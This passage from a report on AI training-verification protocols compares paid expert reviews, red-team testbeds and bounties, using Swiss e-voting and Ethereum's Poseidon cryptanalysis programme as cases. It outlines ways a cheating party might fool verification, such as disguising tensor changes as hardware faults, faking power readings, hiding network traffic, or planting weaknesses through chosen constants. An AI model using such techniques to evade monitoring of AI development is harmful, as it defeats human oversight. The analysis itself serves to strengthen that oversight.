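Hardware faults raise a similar problem. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that chips would silently corrupt data 100 to 1,000 times during a training run of 10 million GPU-hours. Operators of large data centres already study such faults, but a verifier needs to know whether someone could disguise deliberate changes as random faults, which operators have little reason to study.

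Judging the effect of small changes to a tensor takes machine learning expertise. The design checks 4,605 random entries in a typical sampled tensor, which would almost certainly reveal a change to 1% of the tensor's entries but would miss a change to 0.01% of them 63% of the time. Researchers who study hidden backdoors in models may have useful methods for finding out what such a small change could achieve, but someone would have to apply those methods to this protocol.

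Developers could shrink the AI-specific part by training models with 8-bit whole numbers and keeping 32-bit totals, so that rounding no longer depended on the order of addition. The verifier could then check a matrix product AB = C with Freivalds' algorithm, a well-known shortcut that compares A(Br) with Cr for a random vector r. Current chips support this kind of arithmetic, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues know of no leading model whose initial training uses it throughout. Adopting it for verification would therefore require developers to change how they train their most valuable models.

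## Paying experts to review a protocol

Someone will probably have to pay experts to examine the parts of a verification protocol that nobody else uses. In a commissioned review, a sponsor pays experts by the hour, contract or grant, whether or not they find a flaw. The sponsor can name the target or let the experts choose it, as with the 17 six-month stipends for security work described in the Ethereum Foundation's *ETH Rangers Program Recap* (2026).

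### Why pay people who may find nothing

Suppose a specialist could earn $300,000 a year elsewhere and has a 1 in 20 chance of finding a flaw in a year of work. A prize would have to be $6 million to pay as well on average, and the specialist would still earn nothing in 19 years out of 20. A contract buys the same year of work for $300,000. Over many such years, a sponsor would spend about the same either way, but a contract moves the risk to the sponsor, and a government or foundation can bear it much more easily than one researcher can.

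A fee also keeps reviewers working after the easy flaws have been found, when volunteers tend to leave. The contract can require them to report how long they searched and what they could not check, even if they found nothing. Paid reviewers can also examine material the developer will not publish, such as the secret training specification in the June 2026 design.

### What volunteers found in Switzerland's voting system

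Switzerland's online voting system is a useful comparison because it is also a verification protocol with few users and high stakes. Voters and auditors check the authorities' claim that the published result matches the votes people cast. Swiss Post, the national postal company, runs the system. About 55,000 people, just under 1% of the electorate, received the material to vote online in November 2025, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's risk assessment, *Risikobeurteilung Vote électronique der Bundeskanzlei 2026-2* (2026).

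Voters check their votes with a sheet of paper that lists a secret code for each possible answer. After they vote, the website has to display the code for the answer they chose. A hacked computer that changed the vote would not have the right code to display. Several servers then shuffle the encrypted votes, so that nobody can link them to voters, and produce zero-knowledge proofs that they did not add, remove or change any. Auditors check these proofs with separate software.

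In February 2019 Swiss Post published the source code of a new version, which had already gone through a certification procedure. On March 12 Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019), in *Ceci n’est pas une preuve*, showed that an authority could alter votes and still produce a shuffle proof that passed. The proof relied on commitments whose simplest form is

c = g^m · h^r

where m is the committed value, r is a random number, and g and h are public. The commitment is binding only if nobody knows a number x for which h = g^x. Anyone who does know x can open the same commitment to a different value m′ by replacing r with

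r′ = r + (m − m′)/x

Swiss Post's software did not rule out that an authority knew x.

Researchers soon found that the proof of correct decryption was also faulty. Its programmers had made a mistake in the Fiat–Shamir transform, as did the developers of six blockchain proof systems later. Another flaw affected the voters' codes, including those in the older version that cantons were already using. Swiss Post withdrew that version. *How not to prove your election outcome*, by Haines, Lewis and colleagues, attributes the failures to mistaken implementations of cryptographic components.

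During the same weeks, Swiss Post invited hackers to attack the new system. iTnews' *Swiss government invites public to find holes in e-voting system* reported rewards of 30,000 to 50,000 Swiss francs for changing votes without detection. According to SecurityWeek, the government put 250,000 francs into the test, including 100,000 for the security firm that helped run it. The hackers did not break into the system or manipulate any votes, but people who read the source code found the serious flaws.

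The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Redesign and relaunch of trials* (2020) admits that the existing controls and certification missed these flaws and "were not effective enough". Until then, each canton was responsible for having an independent body check the system it used.

### How the Swiss government commissions reviews

The Chancellery began hiring reviewers itself in 2019. Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague, two of the three people who had reported the shuffle flaw, were among the first. The reviews found more vulnerabilities in the older version. Since July 2021 the Chancellery has commissioned regular examinations of the redesigned system.

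Under the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Audit concept v1.6* (2025), the Chancellery picks the reviewers, with at least two for each area where appropriate. The areas are the cryptographic protocol, the software, the infrastructure and its operation, and a penetration test, in which security experts try to break in.

Swiss Post has to give the reviewers the specification, the security proofs, the source code, a running copy with test data and any other document they consider relevant. It also has to name staff who can answer questions and provide a table showing how the system meets each legal requirement. A similar table for an AI verification protocol could list each treaty requirement with the proof or inspection that establishes it, and a requirement with neither would be a gap in the specification.

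Reviewers record each problem on a shared tracker as soon as they find it, then write a report for publication. Swiss Post may respond to the draft, but the reviewers decide whether to change it. They keep the copyright and may publish their own work on the system. The federal government and the cantons, not the reviewers, decide whether the system goes into use, according to the Swiss federal government's *Federal government launches examination of new e-voting system*.

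### What the paid reviewers found

The Swiss Federal Chancellery had published ten batches of reports by May 2026 (*Examination of systems*). Experienced reviewers were still finding serious problems after several rounds. Haines (2024), in *Final Report on Releases 1.4.0 to 1.4.3*, described a flaw that had been in the system for several years and allowed whole ballot boxes to be dropped from the result without detection. A recent change had introduced another flaw, which let an attacker trick an honest server into shuffling and decrypting only some of the votes, threatening their secrecy. The system would have detected that attack, and Swiss Post has since repaired the flaw.

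Haines also found a gap in the mathematical proof of secrecy. The proof was supposed to show that anyone who could break the secrecy of votes could also break the underlying encryption without its key, but one step used the key. Haines still believed that the system met the definition of secrecy.

Haenni, Koenig and Locher (2026) next examined the versions released in 2025. They reported 27 new issues in *Examination of the Swiss Post Internet Voting System*, some as small as a needlessly complicated algorithm. Another 62 issues from their 2024 review were still awaiting planned repairs. Swiss Post intends to fix most of these in a fully redesigned protocol, due in 2026 or 2027, much of which reviewers will have to examine from scratch.

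Swiss Post also runs a permanent bounty programme, as the law requires, and offers up to €230,000 for a critical flaw. By the end of March 2026 it had received 1,108 reports, six of which described high-severity flaws, and had paid out €244,900. Few reports seem to concern the cryptography. In Swiss Post's *Results from the bug bounty programme, update 30 September 2025* (2025), none of the 103 reports from the previous three months was about the cryptographic protocol, and Swiss Post had rejected 84 of them.

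A public hacking test in July 2026 was similar. Writing for Swiss Post in *Hacker test passed*, Dauner (2026) counts 85 reports and six confirmed findings. The most serious could have made the voting server unavailable but did not endanger votes already cast.

The paid reviewers have therefore found deeper flaws in the protocol than these bounty reports describe. The comparison is imperfect because the people best able to find such flaws were often already under contract and reported them through that work. A fair comparison would also need the total cost of the reviews.

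The examinations did not prevent an operational failure either. In March 2026 the canton of Basel-Stadt could not decrypt its electronic ballot box, so it could not count the votes inside. It has suspended online voting until the end of the year.

### Lucid's testbed

Lucid's testbed, announced in 2026, applies a similar division between builder and reviewer to AI verification. Lucid builds and repairs the system, and a government-funded research institute in Europe hosts it on a working cluster and directs the attacks. Lucid does not see the test plan in advance. Before testing starts, the two sides agree on how to publish the results, including negative ones.

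The first version covers two servers with eight H100 GPUs each. It tests three families of claim:

- where the computation runs, which a tamper-resistant identity for each server is meant to establish;
- what the chips are doing, which the system checks by comparing a declared list of jobs with measurements of power and network traffic;
- which model is loaded, which secure hardware on the processors certifies.

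The red team will try to replace firmware, forge certificates, fake power readings, hide network traffic and tamper with the equipment. Lucid wants the system to estimate computation from power use to within 10%, and to detect network traffic above a set limit and unauthorised movement of the GPUs. Lucid also promises to fix every vulnerability rated high or critical. The project is due to last 18 months.

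Lucid states its limits and says that its system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". Its 16 GPUs are far fewer than a frontier cluster has, and nobody has solved the problem of scaling to 100,000. The system cannot detect undeclared computers, and it measures and limits information leaks without eliminating them. Scale also matters for its targets, because a 10% error on 16 GPUs amounts to less than two chips, but on 100,000 GPUs it could hide the work of 10,000 if the errors all went in the same direction.

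The testbed will also provide little evidence about zero-knowledge proofs of training. Its first version relies on secure hardware and measurements, so its red team needs different skills from those needed to check the floating-point circuits in the June 2026 design.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* described the testbed as already operating in 2026. Lucid does not seem to have published any red-team results yet, which is unsurprising this early in the project. The first results will be a good test of the arrangement, especially if they reflect badly on Lucid.

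### Who pays and what it might cost

Governments provide some of the money for AI verification. For example, the institute that hosts Lucid's testbed receives public funding. Philanthropic foundations are also interested. FAR.AI's *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026) invited research funders, and its speakers included Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker.

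The workshop's five research topics give a rough idea of the balance between building verification systems and attacking them. One topic was how to test the systems against adversaries. The other four were mainly about ways to build them, although they included questions about security. Research topics are a poor measure of spending, and a grant to build a system may also pay for some testing. Funders could clarify the balance by reporting separately what they spend on building and on testing.

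The model used earlier gives a rough estimate of the cost of a serious search, assuming each expert-year costs $300,000. It again assumes a 50% chance that the protocol has a flaw and an average discovery rate of 0.1 per expert-year.

| Work | Expert-years | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A 180-hour review | 0.1 | $30,000 |
| Two full-time reviewers for a year | 2 | $600,000 |
| Reducing the chance of an undiscovered flaw to 5%, if all flaws are equally hard to find | 29 | $9 million |
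| The same reduction, if difficulty varies widely (g = 1) | 180 | $54 million |

One team spent only 180 hours examining Swiss Post's infrastructure in 2021 and 2022, and found 24 failures to comply with the rules. The team was checking documents against a list of requirements, which is much quicker than looking for an unknown flaw in a new proof system.

States that want to regulate frontier AI could afford a $9 million search. It would cost about as much as using the June 2026 design to verify a single $100 million training run, if the overhead is at the upper end of the estimate. Even $54 million is only about half the price of the run.

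It may be harder to find the ten or so full-time specialists who could finish such a search in three years. Most of the 24 people who wrote the four attack papers presumably have other jobs. The Chancellery's 2026 risk assessment for its own, much smaller programme lists a shortage of qualified independent experts among the risks that need special observation. Officials can meet experts at conferences but cannot guarantee that they will agree to do the work.

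Higher fees would attract some people from neighbouring fields, such as auditors of blockchain proofs. Training others takes longer, and few will retrain for a single short contract. A sponsor that promised five years of work would be more likely to increase the number of qualified reviewers.

### Whether paid reviewers can stay independent

Reviewers who hope for another contract have a reason to go easy on the client. Haenni's team has reported to the Chancellery repeatedly since 2022, so it could lose a steady client. The Swiss arrangement reduces the problem because the client is not the company under review and reviewers can publish. Their reports have been blunt. Haines wrote that the system did not comply with the legal requirements for clear specifications and proven security.

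But the Chancellery also oversees the trials and has an interest in their success. The reviewers could criticise the system freely but had no power to stop it. The Chancellery concluded from their reviews that the system was secure enough for its limited use, and put the remaining work on a list of improvements.

A sponsor could better protect reviewers' independence by committing to several rounds in advance, so that a harsh report would not lose them their next contract. It could also hide some known flaws in the material and count how many the reviewers found. If a team found only three out of ten, the sponsor would have reason to doubt its favourable verdict on the rest of the material. The planted flaws would have to resemble real ones, which is difficult when nobody knows what the real ones look like.

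Hiring the same experts again saves them months of preparation, but they may keep overlooking the same things. The ballot-box flaw that Haines reported in 2024 had existed for several years. A sponsor that can afford two teams would probably do best to keep one that knows the system and regularly replace the other.

### What happens when the contract ends

A protocol may stay in use for decades after experts review it. In that time, new versions can introduce new flaws, and attack techniques improve. Swiss law therefore requires a complete examination every two to three years, and the Chancellery also orders targeted reviews when Swiss Post changes the system. A recent change introduced a secrecy flaw, which shows why the targeted reviews are necessary.

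Lucid's project has no such guarantee after its 18 months. It plans to leave behind an open design, a record of the attacks and a method for repeating them. These would make the next review easier, but it would still need funding. A treaty could include a permanent budget for reviews, just as it would have to pay for inspectors. It could also require its parties to stop relying on a protocol that had not been reviewed recently enough, so that cutting the budget would have immediate consequences.

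### Rival states and their own agencies

States that distrust each other may not accept reviewers paid by the other side. Each state would probably ask its own intelligence agency to examine the protocol. The agency might be very good at this, but it would have a reason to keep secret any flaw it found.

Suppose that secretly exploiting the flaw is worth G to the agency's own state, and that the state would lose L if its rival exploited it. If r is the chance that the rival also finds the flaw, reporting it is worthwhile only when

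rL > G

If the rival has a 1 in 5 chance of finding the flaw, reporting it would be worthwhile only if the rival's cheating would do more than five times as much harm as the state's own cheating would do good. An agency that thinks its rival is less skilled would be even less willing to report.

Public reviewers help because anyone with the right skills can check whether a published attack works, without having to trust the person who published it or the government that paid for it. States need to trust reviewers only when they report finding nothing, and each state can then ask its own agency for a second opinion. Public and agency review can therefore coexist. A state could also refuse a component without explaining why, although its rival might suspect it of stalling.

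Governments could do some testing jointly. Amodo points to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Similar teams could attack a verification system on neutral ground, under a publication agreement like Lucid's. Each government might still hold back its best techniques.

Public funding can improve the odds that someone outside the agencies finds a flaw first, although it cannot stop agencies from searching in secret. At the assumed salary, the ten public experts in the earlier example would cost $3 million a year. Their chance of finding a given flaw first would be 67% against one agency with five equally good experts, and 50% against two rival agencies with five each.

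## Bounties and prizes for attacks

A sponsor can also offer a bounty, a sum promised to whoever first demonstrates a specified attack. Anyone can try, including people the sponsor would never have thought of hiring, and the sponsor pays only if someone succeeds.

Much of the experience with bounties for cryptographic designs comes from the Ethereum Foundation. Since 2021 it has announced about $2.7 million in bounties, prizes and related grants for research on hash functions and proof systems that its blockchain might use. The June 2026 design for verifying AI training relies on some of the same ones.

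### When a search is worth the cost

For someone who cares only about money, trying for a bounty makes sense if

pB > c

where p is the chance of winning, B is the prize and c is the cost of trying. A search that costs $100,000 and has a 10% chance of success therefore needs a prize above $1 million. Most people would want considerably more to make up for the risk.

Competition lowers p, each team's chance of winning the prize. Suppose the 10% is the chance that the design contains a flaw that any competent team would find. If ten teams search, each has a 1% chance of finding it first, so a $1 million prize is worth only $10,000 to each team. To attract three teams, the sponsor would have to offer about $3 million. It would pay out $300,000 on average, the same as for three commissioned reviews, but would have to set aside the full $3 million.

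The prize can be smaller if the search has other rewards. If a team expects to publish partial results worth $60,000 to it whether or not it wins, its remaining cost is $40,000 and a $400,000 prize is enough. Bounties should therefore work best in fields where researchers already get credit for partial results.

### Scaled-down challenges

Few people will risk $100,000 on attacking a full design. A scaled-down challenge instead offers a deliberately weakened version, so that partial progress can count. If an attempt takes $5,000 of work and has an even chance of success, any prize above $10,000 makes it worthwhile. A series of such challenges also shows how quickly the difficulty grows. HeroX, a website that hosts prize contests, offers $10,000 for recovering secret keys from a series that runs from trivial to hopeless (22 to 255 bits of difficulty).

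The hash function Poseidon is easy to weaken in this way. It scrambles a short list of numbers in repeated rounds. A full round raises every number to a small power, while a partial round raises only one. Each round also multiplies the list by a fixed matrix to mix the numbers. One common version works on 16 numbers modulo a 31-bit prime called KoalaBear, with 8 full rounds and 20 partial rounds.

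The usual puzzle, known as CICO (constrained input, constrained output), is to find an input with zeros in certain places that gives an output with zeros in certain places. An attacker can treat part of the input as an unknown x, which makes the output a polynomial in x, and look for a root. If each round cubes the numbers, the polynomial's degree triples every round, reaching about 59,000 after 10 rounds and 23 trillion after 28. Removing a few rounds therefore makes the puzzle feasible to solve.

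Anyone can check a claimed solution by running the function once, so neither the sponsor nor the winner has to rely on a panel of judges.

### The first hash bounties

The Ethereum Foundation's *ZK Hash Function Cryptanalysis Bounties* offered $200,000 in 2021 and 2022 for attacks on four hash functions: Rescue Prime, Feistel-MiMC, Poseidon and Reinforced Concrete. Individual prizes ranged from $4,000 to $26,000. The first correct solution won, and the winner had to supply a technical report within a month. The Foundation misjudged the difficulty of its original Feistel-MiMC and Poseidon challenges and had to replace them after people broke them.

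The Foundation and the company Protocol Labs also offered $20,000 per challenge for collisions in another version of MiMC, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Bounties*. A collision is a pair of different inputs with the same hash. One target had 80-bit security instead of the usual 128.

These programmes spread modest sums over several designs. When the Foundation considered making Poseidon part of Ethereum itself, it focused on that function and also paid for other kinds of research.

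### The Poseidon Cryptanalysis Initiative

The new programme began in November 2024. The Ethereum Foundation's *Cryptanalysis Bounties and Research Grants* (2024) announced a $500,000 fund for breaking reduced versions of Poseidon, writing papers on theoretical attacks and filling gaps in earlier analysis. By May 2026 the budget had tripled. Khovratovich's *Poseidon Cryptanalysis Initiative 2024–2026* (2026) gives the following ceilings.

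| Budget line | Ceiling | What earns the money |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty 2025 | $130,000 | Solving CICO puzzles on reduced versions |
| Bounty 2026 | $150,000 | Solving CICO and two other kinds of puzzle |
| Attack awards 2026 | $90,000 | Publishing attacks that improve on the 2025 records |
| Collision prize | $992,000 | Finding partial collisions in the full function |
| Short-term grants 2026 | $160,000 | Three to six months of research on a set question |

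Dmitry Khovratovich is both an organiser of the programme and one of Poseidon's designers. To limit the conflict of interest, Poseidon's designers take no part in decisions on grants and bounties.

The 2025 round offered challenges at four levels, rated at 24, 28, 32 and 40 bits. Each extra bit means twice as much estimated work. Khovratovich's table lists these claims:

| Version | Claimed | Dates of claims | Unclaimed at the close |
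|---|---|---|---|
| 31-bit prime (KoalaBear) | $4,000, $6,000, $10,000 | November 29 to December 5, 2024 | None listed |
| 255-bit prime | $4,000, $6,000 | December 9 and 31, 2024 | $10,000, $15,000 |
| 64-bit prime | $4,000, $6,000, $10,000 | April 23 to May 24, 2025 | $15,000 |
| 31-bit prime (Mersenne) | $4,000, $15,000 | November 2025 | None listed |

The claims add up to $69,000, and $40,000 in harder challenges remained when the round closed on December 1, 2025. The true total was probably higher. Bak, Bariant and colleagues (2026) report in *Claiming bounties on small scale Poseidon and Poseidon2 instances* that the Foundation confirmed their solutions to the first three challenges for both 31-bit primes, but the table omits two of the three for the Mersenne prime. Those two would add $16,000 at the same prices. An AI model made the slides from Khovratovich's instructions, which may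 explain the omission.

The Foundation advertised the programme on the IACR's website on November 28, 2024. The first claim is dated the next day, and people had claimed $20,000 of the prize money within a week. That speed suggests that experts already had suitable methods and needed only a reason to apply them.

Other results took new work. Bak and colleagues developed a new way to eliminate unknowns from the equations for the 31-bit challenges. Two teams sped up attacks with the Graeffe transform, an old technique for finding roots of polynomials. Zhao and Ding (2025) explained how to use it on the bounty challenges, and *Attacking Poseidon via Graeffe-Based Root-Finding over NTT-Friendly Fields* (Sanso and Vitto, 2025) tested it on them. Sanso also helps run the programme.

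### Grants and workshops

The grants paid for work on questions that did not make good puzzles. One from 2025 was for a formula giving the amount of computation that Gröbner basis attacks need for every combination of full and partial rounds. Gröbner bases are a standard tool for solving systems of polynomial equations. Khovratovich describes the work as partially delivered.

A grant to Simula, a Norwegian research institute, paid for a faster way to compute such bases for Poseidon. Simula's *Strengthening trust in the cryptographic algorithm “Poseidon”* reports that the parameters most relevant in practice showed no sign of weakness against algebraic attacks, while some others were weaker than earlier analysis had predicted.

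The Ethereum Foundation's *Poseidon Short Term Grants* (2026) were worth $20,000 to $40,000 each. Topics included attacks by quantum computers and attacks on proofs that use Poseidon for the Fiat–Shamir transform. Grantees had to publish everything, and Poseidon's designers were ineligible. Applications opened on May 11, but Khovratovich's slides from the day before already matched three topics with teams at Aalto University, TU Graz and ETH Zurich, which suggests that the organisers knew most of the people who could do the work.

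The programme also held six workshops and retreats between January 2025 and May 2026, most alongside cryptography conferences. The events gave researchers an audience for results that might otherwise have interested few people.

### The attack that changed the target

*Skipping Class* (Merz and Rodríguez García, February 2026) describes an attack on Poseidon2, which saves computation by using a matrix that mixes the numbers less thoroughly. The attacker chooses inputs for which the power maps in some rounds do not add to the degree of the equations, and can in effect skip those rounds. According to Khovratovich, the attack can skip about one full round for every four numbers in the list, or about four rounds when there are 16 numbers.

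For one recommended set of parameters, the attack improved on the best earlier algebraic collision attack by a factor of 2^106. Poseidon2 still kept its claimed security level because its designers had included a large margin.

The attack also exposed a weakness in how researchers had tested such functions. They commonly measured security with CICO puzzles, assuming that a real attack would be at least as hard. Merz and Rodríguez García found what they believe are the first cases in Poseidon2 where finding a preimage, an input that produces a given hash, is easier than solving the matching puzzle. A sponsor that tracked only the puzzle records would have overestimated the security of the hash.

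The programme switched to the original function, now often called Poseidon1, whose matrix mixes as thoroughly as possible. Khovratovich gives a bound that explains why this helps. Let t be the number of entries in the list. Let b be the matrix's branch number, the smallest possible count of nonzero entries in an input and its output together, for any input that is not all zeros. Skipping an even number m of rounds requires

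b ≤ 4t/m

The matrix in Poseidon1 has b = t + 1, the highest possible value. Skipping four rounds is impossible because it would require b ≤ t. The bound does not rule out skipping three rounds, and one of the 2026 grant topics was to determine whether that is possible.

Khovratovich attributes the switch to the February paper, but he also lists a decision on Poseidon2 under an October 2025 retreat. The organisers may have known about the attack before the paper came out, or they may already have had other doubts.

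### The $992,000 collision prize

The largest prize was for collisions in the full version of Poseidon1, meaning two inputs whose outputs agreed in q numbers. It was $32,000 for q = 3 and doubled with each further number, up to $512,000 for q = 7. Khovratovich says the prize was announced at a workshop in May 2025, but Inabinet (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation Charts Post-Quantum Future, Announces $1M Prize*, reported it as new in January 2026.

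Someone claimed the $32,000 on April 6, 2026, but this does not necessarily indicate a weakness in Poseidon. For any hash function that outputs 31-bit numbers, a generic search finds two inputs whose outputs match in q of those numbers after about 2^(31q/2) attempts. For q = 3, that is roughly 100 trillion hashes, which is feasible with rented computers. Each additional matching number multiplies the work by about 46,000 but only doubles the prize. Beyond the first level or two, nobody could profit without a new idea, so a claim there would have been evidence against Poseidon.

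The prize was due to stay open until January 2029, but the Foundation paused it on August 1, 2026. The day before, Sunghyeon Jo of the Georgia Institute of Technology had submitted a collision in all 16 outputs of the full 28-round function. Jo (2026) explains in *Midpoint Reset* that the attack works only if the attacker chooses the mixing matrix after the function's other constants are fixed. The attack therefore does not break Poseidon as people use it.

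In *Slipway*, Vitto (2026) solved a CICO puzzle on the same full-round version, also with a specially constructed matrix. The attack kept the degree of the equations at 3^10 instead of the expected 3^28. Both matrices pass the relevant checks that Poseidon's designers prescribe. In a protocol between rival states, a state that chose the matrix could therefore build in a secret weakness. The states would need to fix every constant by a procedure that neither can manipulate, or use a function whose constants are already standard.

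The Foundation does not seem to have said whether Jo's submission influenced the pause. *The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash* links the pause to the Foundation's move away from Poseidon, which a Foundation researcher announced 12 days later.

Whatever the reason, anyone who had spent months on the next level lost the chance to be paid. Entrants in future contests must allow for this risk. If the sponsor has only a 50% chance of still paying when they succeed, the $100,000 search described above needs a prize of $2 million. A sponsor can reassure entrants by giving the money to an independent trustee who must keep the offer open until a fixed date.

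### What the Poseidon money bought

By July 2026 people had claimed between $117,000 and $150,000 in bounties and collision prizes, about a tenth of the amount on offer. This excludes grants and awards that the organisers had yet to decide. At the $300,000 per expert-year assumed earlier, the money claimed would have paid for at most half an expert-year.

The Foundation got much more work than that. Bak's team alone had five members, who probably earned about $46,000 from the 2025 round, or about $9,000 each. Most of them worked for French public institutions, which presumably paid their salaries. The prizes mainly persuaded already skilled and salaried people to work on Poseidon instead of something else. An AI verification protocol would have fewer such people to attract, so each dollar would probably buy less work.

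The attacks kept improving in 2026. The zero-test puzzle asks for a polynomial equation that the outputs always satisfy. Solvers had reached 7 partial rounds in early June and 12 by July 27. *Top Gun* (Sanso and Vitto, 2026) introduced another way to limit the degree of the equations, although the recommended parameters remained secure.

The programme never settled how hard it would be to attack the full function. Khovratovich had hoped for a "public certificate of confidence" that would emerge from a record of good researchers trying many kinds of attack, rather than from any document. The bounties were for algebraic puzzles, so people worked on those, and in May 2026 the slides still described quantum attacks and the Fiat–Shamir transform as largely unexplored.

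Publication could also have been faster. The claims for KoalaBear date from November and December 2024, but Bak and colleagues posted their paper on January 30, 2026, two months after the round closed. A team that reveals its method after winning one level helps its rivals with the next, so it has a reason to wait. The 2021 rules reduce this problem by setting a one-month deadline for reports.

### The Proximity Prize

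In 2025 the Foundation also offered $1 million to whoever proved or disproved a group of conjectures about Reed–Solomon codes. Many proof systems depend on these conjectures for their efficiency. *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues, 2025) includes RISC Zero, the virtual machine in the June 2026 design, among the systems that use the relevant technique.

In such a system, the prover turns its data into a polynomial with k coefficients and writes down a list of the polynomial's values at n points, where n is larger than k. This list is called a codeword. Two different codewords agree at fewer than k points, so a prover who changes the data has to change most of the list. The verifier reads only a few randomly chosen positions and must first check that the list is at least close to a codeword.

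A prover usually commits to many lists, and testing each one would be slow. For two lists f and g, the verifier picks a random number z and tests only the combination f + zg. This is safe if the code has a "proximity gap", meaning that when f + zg is close to the code for more than a few values of z, f and g must be close to it too.

The size of the proof depends on how close they need to be. Let ρ be k/n, and let δ be the share of wrong values above which the test must reject a list. Each position the verifier reads catches a bad list with probability about δ, so a cheater survives s readings with probability (1 − δ)^s. Mathematicians had proved the proximity gap for δ up to about 1 − √ρ and conjectured it up to about 1 − ρ. The cheater's chance is therefore about ρ^(s/2) with the proven limit and ρ^s with the conjectured one. If ρ is one half, reducing the cheater's chance to 2^−128 takes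 256 readings with the proven limit and 128 with the conjectured one, and many developers chose 128.

Three papers showed that this was too optimistic:

- Diamond and Gruen (2025), in *On the Distribution of the Distances of Random Words*, disproved one version of the conjecture with codes whose ρ shrinks towards zero. The archive received the paper on October 28.
- Crites and Stewart (2025), in *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*, received on November 5, disproved three related conjectures and proposed slightly weaker replacements.
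- Ben-Sasson and colleagues, received on November 6, showed that for some codes the number of misleading values of z grows faster than the conjecture allows. They also strengthened the proven part, cutting the bound on a cheater's chance there by a factor of about n, which can be a million or more.

One reason for the failure is that a corrupted list can be close to many codewords at once. The forum post *When Lists Go Super Saiyan* shows this with a tiny code of 12 points and 5 coefficients. Changing 6 of the 12 values at random produced a list that was within 6 changes of 48 codewords on average.

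The practical damage seems limited. zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps* estimates that moving to the nearest parameters not yet ruled out makes proofs up to 2–3% larger, while returning to the proven range doubles their size. Neither change has much effect on proving time. But Fenzi and Sanso's *Small-field hash-based SNARGs are less sound than conjectured* (December 2025) describes further attacks that affect parameters in use.

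Proof size matters for a blockchain because many computers must check every proof. States checking a training run could easily accept a proof of 400 kilobytes instead of 200, so they have little reason to rely on the conjectures in a verification protocol.

### Did the prize cause the papers?

The timing suggests that the prize may have prompted the papers. Veridise's *Proximity Gap and Correlated Agreement*, published on November 19, reports that the announcement immediately sparked interest and that new results followed within days. *When Lists Go Super Saiyan* also describes the papers as "driven by" the prize.

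But the results appeared too soon after the prize was announced for it to have prompted most of the work. In a long, technical paper dated November 7, Ben-Sasson and colleagues describe the prize as recently announced. Four of the five researchers had helped formulate the conjecture, and three work for StarkWare, whose products use the affected kind of proof. They also cite another paper from that year, in which Diamond and Gruen disproved a related conjecture. According to an unsigned summary on HackMD, Crites and Stewart's result grew out of their attack on threshold signatures, which they presented at Crypto 2025. Threshold signature schemes split a secret key among several people using a method closely related to Reed–Solomon codes.

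The prize may still have encouraged people to finish and publish sooner, but its influence on later work is clearer. *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, April 2026) sets out the remaining questions in detail. Fenzi and Sanso also mention the prize when explaining why their attacks matter.

In August the Foundation turned one of the questions into a contest. Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026) describes how entrants use AI agents to prove increasingly strong security bounds for one fixed code, with 128 bits as the goal. A program checks that each submission proves exactly the required statement, and the proof-checking language Lean verifies the proof. Accepted proofs become public immediately, so everyone can build on them. This avoids the delay that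 affected the Poseidon bounties, although entrants may still keep unfinished ideas to themselves.

### What bounties cannot do

An unclaimed prize is hard to interpret. The $40,000 left over from 2025 might mean that the remaining challenges were too hard or that they paid too little. A 40-bit challenge should take about 65,000 times as much work as a 24-bit one, but the prize rose only from $4,000 to $15,000. Khovratovich says the best method had reached its limit because the polynomials became too large. The unclaimed prizes suggest that nobody had a much better method that they were willing to reveal for $15,000, but they are weaker evidence of what a government could do with $15 million.

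Specification gaps are also hard to turn into puzzles, because the sponsor has to define success in advance. The tailored models that Luck and colleagues described came with valid proofs of their scores, so a bounty for forging a proof would have gone unclaimed. A sponsor who had known to offer a bounty for tailored models could have repaired the protocol instead. A judged award for unexpected attacks can cover more, but entrants have to trust the judges. The Poseidon programme's attack awards were a compromise, paying at least $5,000 for any published algebraic attack that improved on the records.

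Finally, a cheating state will not sell its exploit. A $1 million prize, for example, would not persuade it to reveal how it is hiding a $100 million training run. The state might also offer an independent researcher more than the sponsor does. The prize can still help by bringing in people who would never work for a cheater. If it raises public effort from half an expert to two, and the state has five, the public's chance of finding a given flaw first rises from 9% to 29%, though the state remains more likely to do so.

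### A challenge for an AI verification protocol

The multiply-and-add circuit in the June 2026 design would be a good target for a bounty. It is supposed to prove what result a particular GPU would produce when multiplying two numbers and adding a third.

The sponsor would publish the circuit, the proof system and a reference program that imitates the GPU. An entrant would submit the three numbers, a wrong result and a proof. A server would run the verifier on the proof and the reference program on the inputs. If the verifier accepted the proof but the reference program gave a different result, the entrant would win.

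The costs and chances below are invented, and the prizes are somewhat above the break-even point for a single team.

| What the verifier must accept | Cost of an attempt | Chance of success | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong result in an 8-bit version with one necessary constraint removed | $2,000 | 1 in 2 | $6,000 |
| Any wrong result in the full circuit | $30,000 | 1 in 10 | $400,000 |
| A wrong result chosen at random by the server | $60,000 | 1 in 20 | $1.5 million |

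The easiest level would teach people the circuit and show whether they can find a flaw that is known to exist. The hardest level matches a cheater's goal, since someone who can prove any result can fabricate a training run. If one team attempted each level, the sponsor would pay $118,000 on average but would have to set aside $1.9 million.

A smaller prize could go to anyone who finds an input for which the reference program and the real GPU give different outputs. This would attract engineers who know the hardware but not the cryptography, and the server could check each claim by running the input on both.

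The rules should fix every constant and software version in advance, because Jo and Vitto showed how much an attacker can do with one free choice. They should also require a public report within a month of each win. The sponsor could pay $2,000 to each of the first 50 entrants who fail but submit a credible log of their hours and methods. This would cost at most $100,000, and the verifier could use the logs to judge how hard people had tried before treating an unclaimed prize as evidence that the protocol is secure.

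## A dedicated public competition

In a public competition, organisers publish requirements, invite anyone to submit a design that meets them, and narrow the field over several years while entrants and others try to break the submissions. NIST chose the AES cipher and the SHA-3 hash function this way. A bounty, by contrast, pays people to attack a design that a sponsor has already chosen.

### How a competition attracts attention

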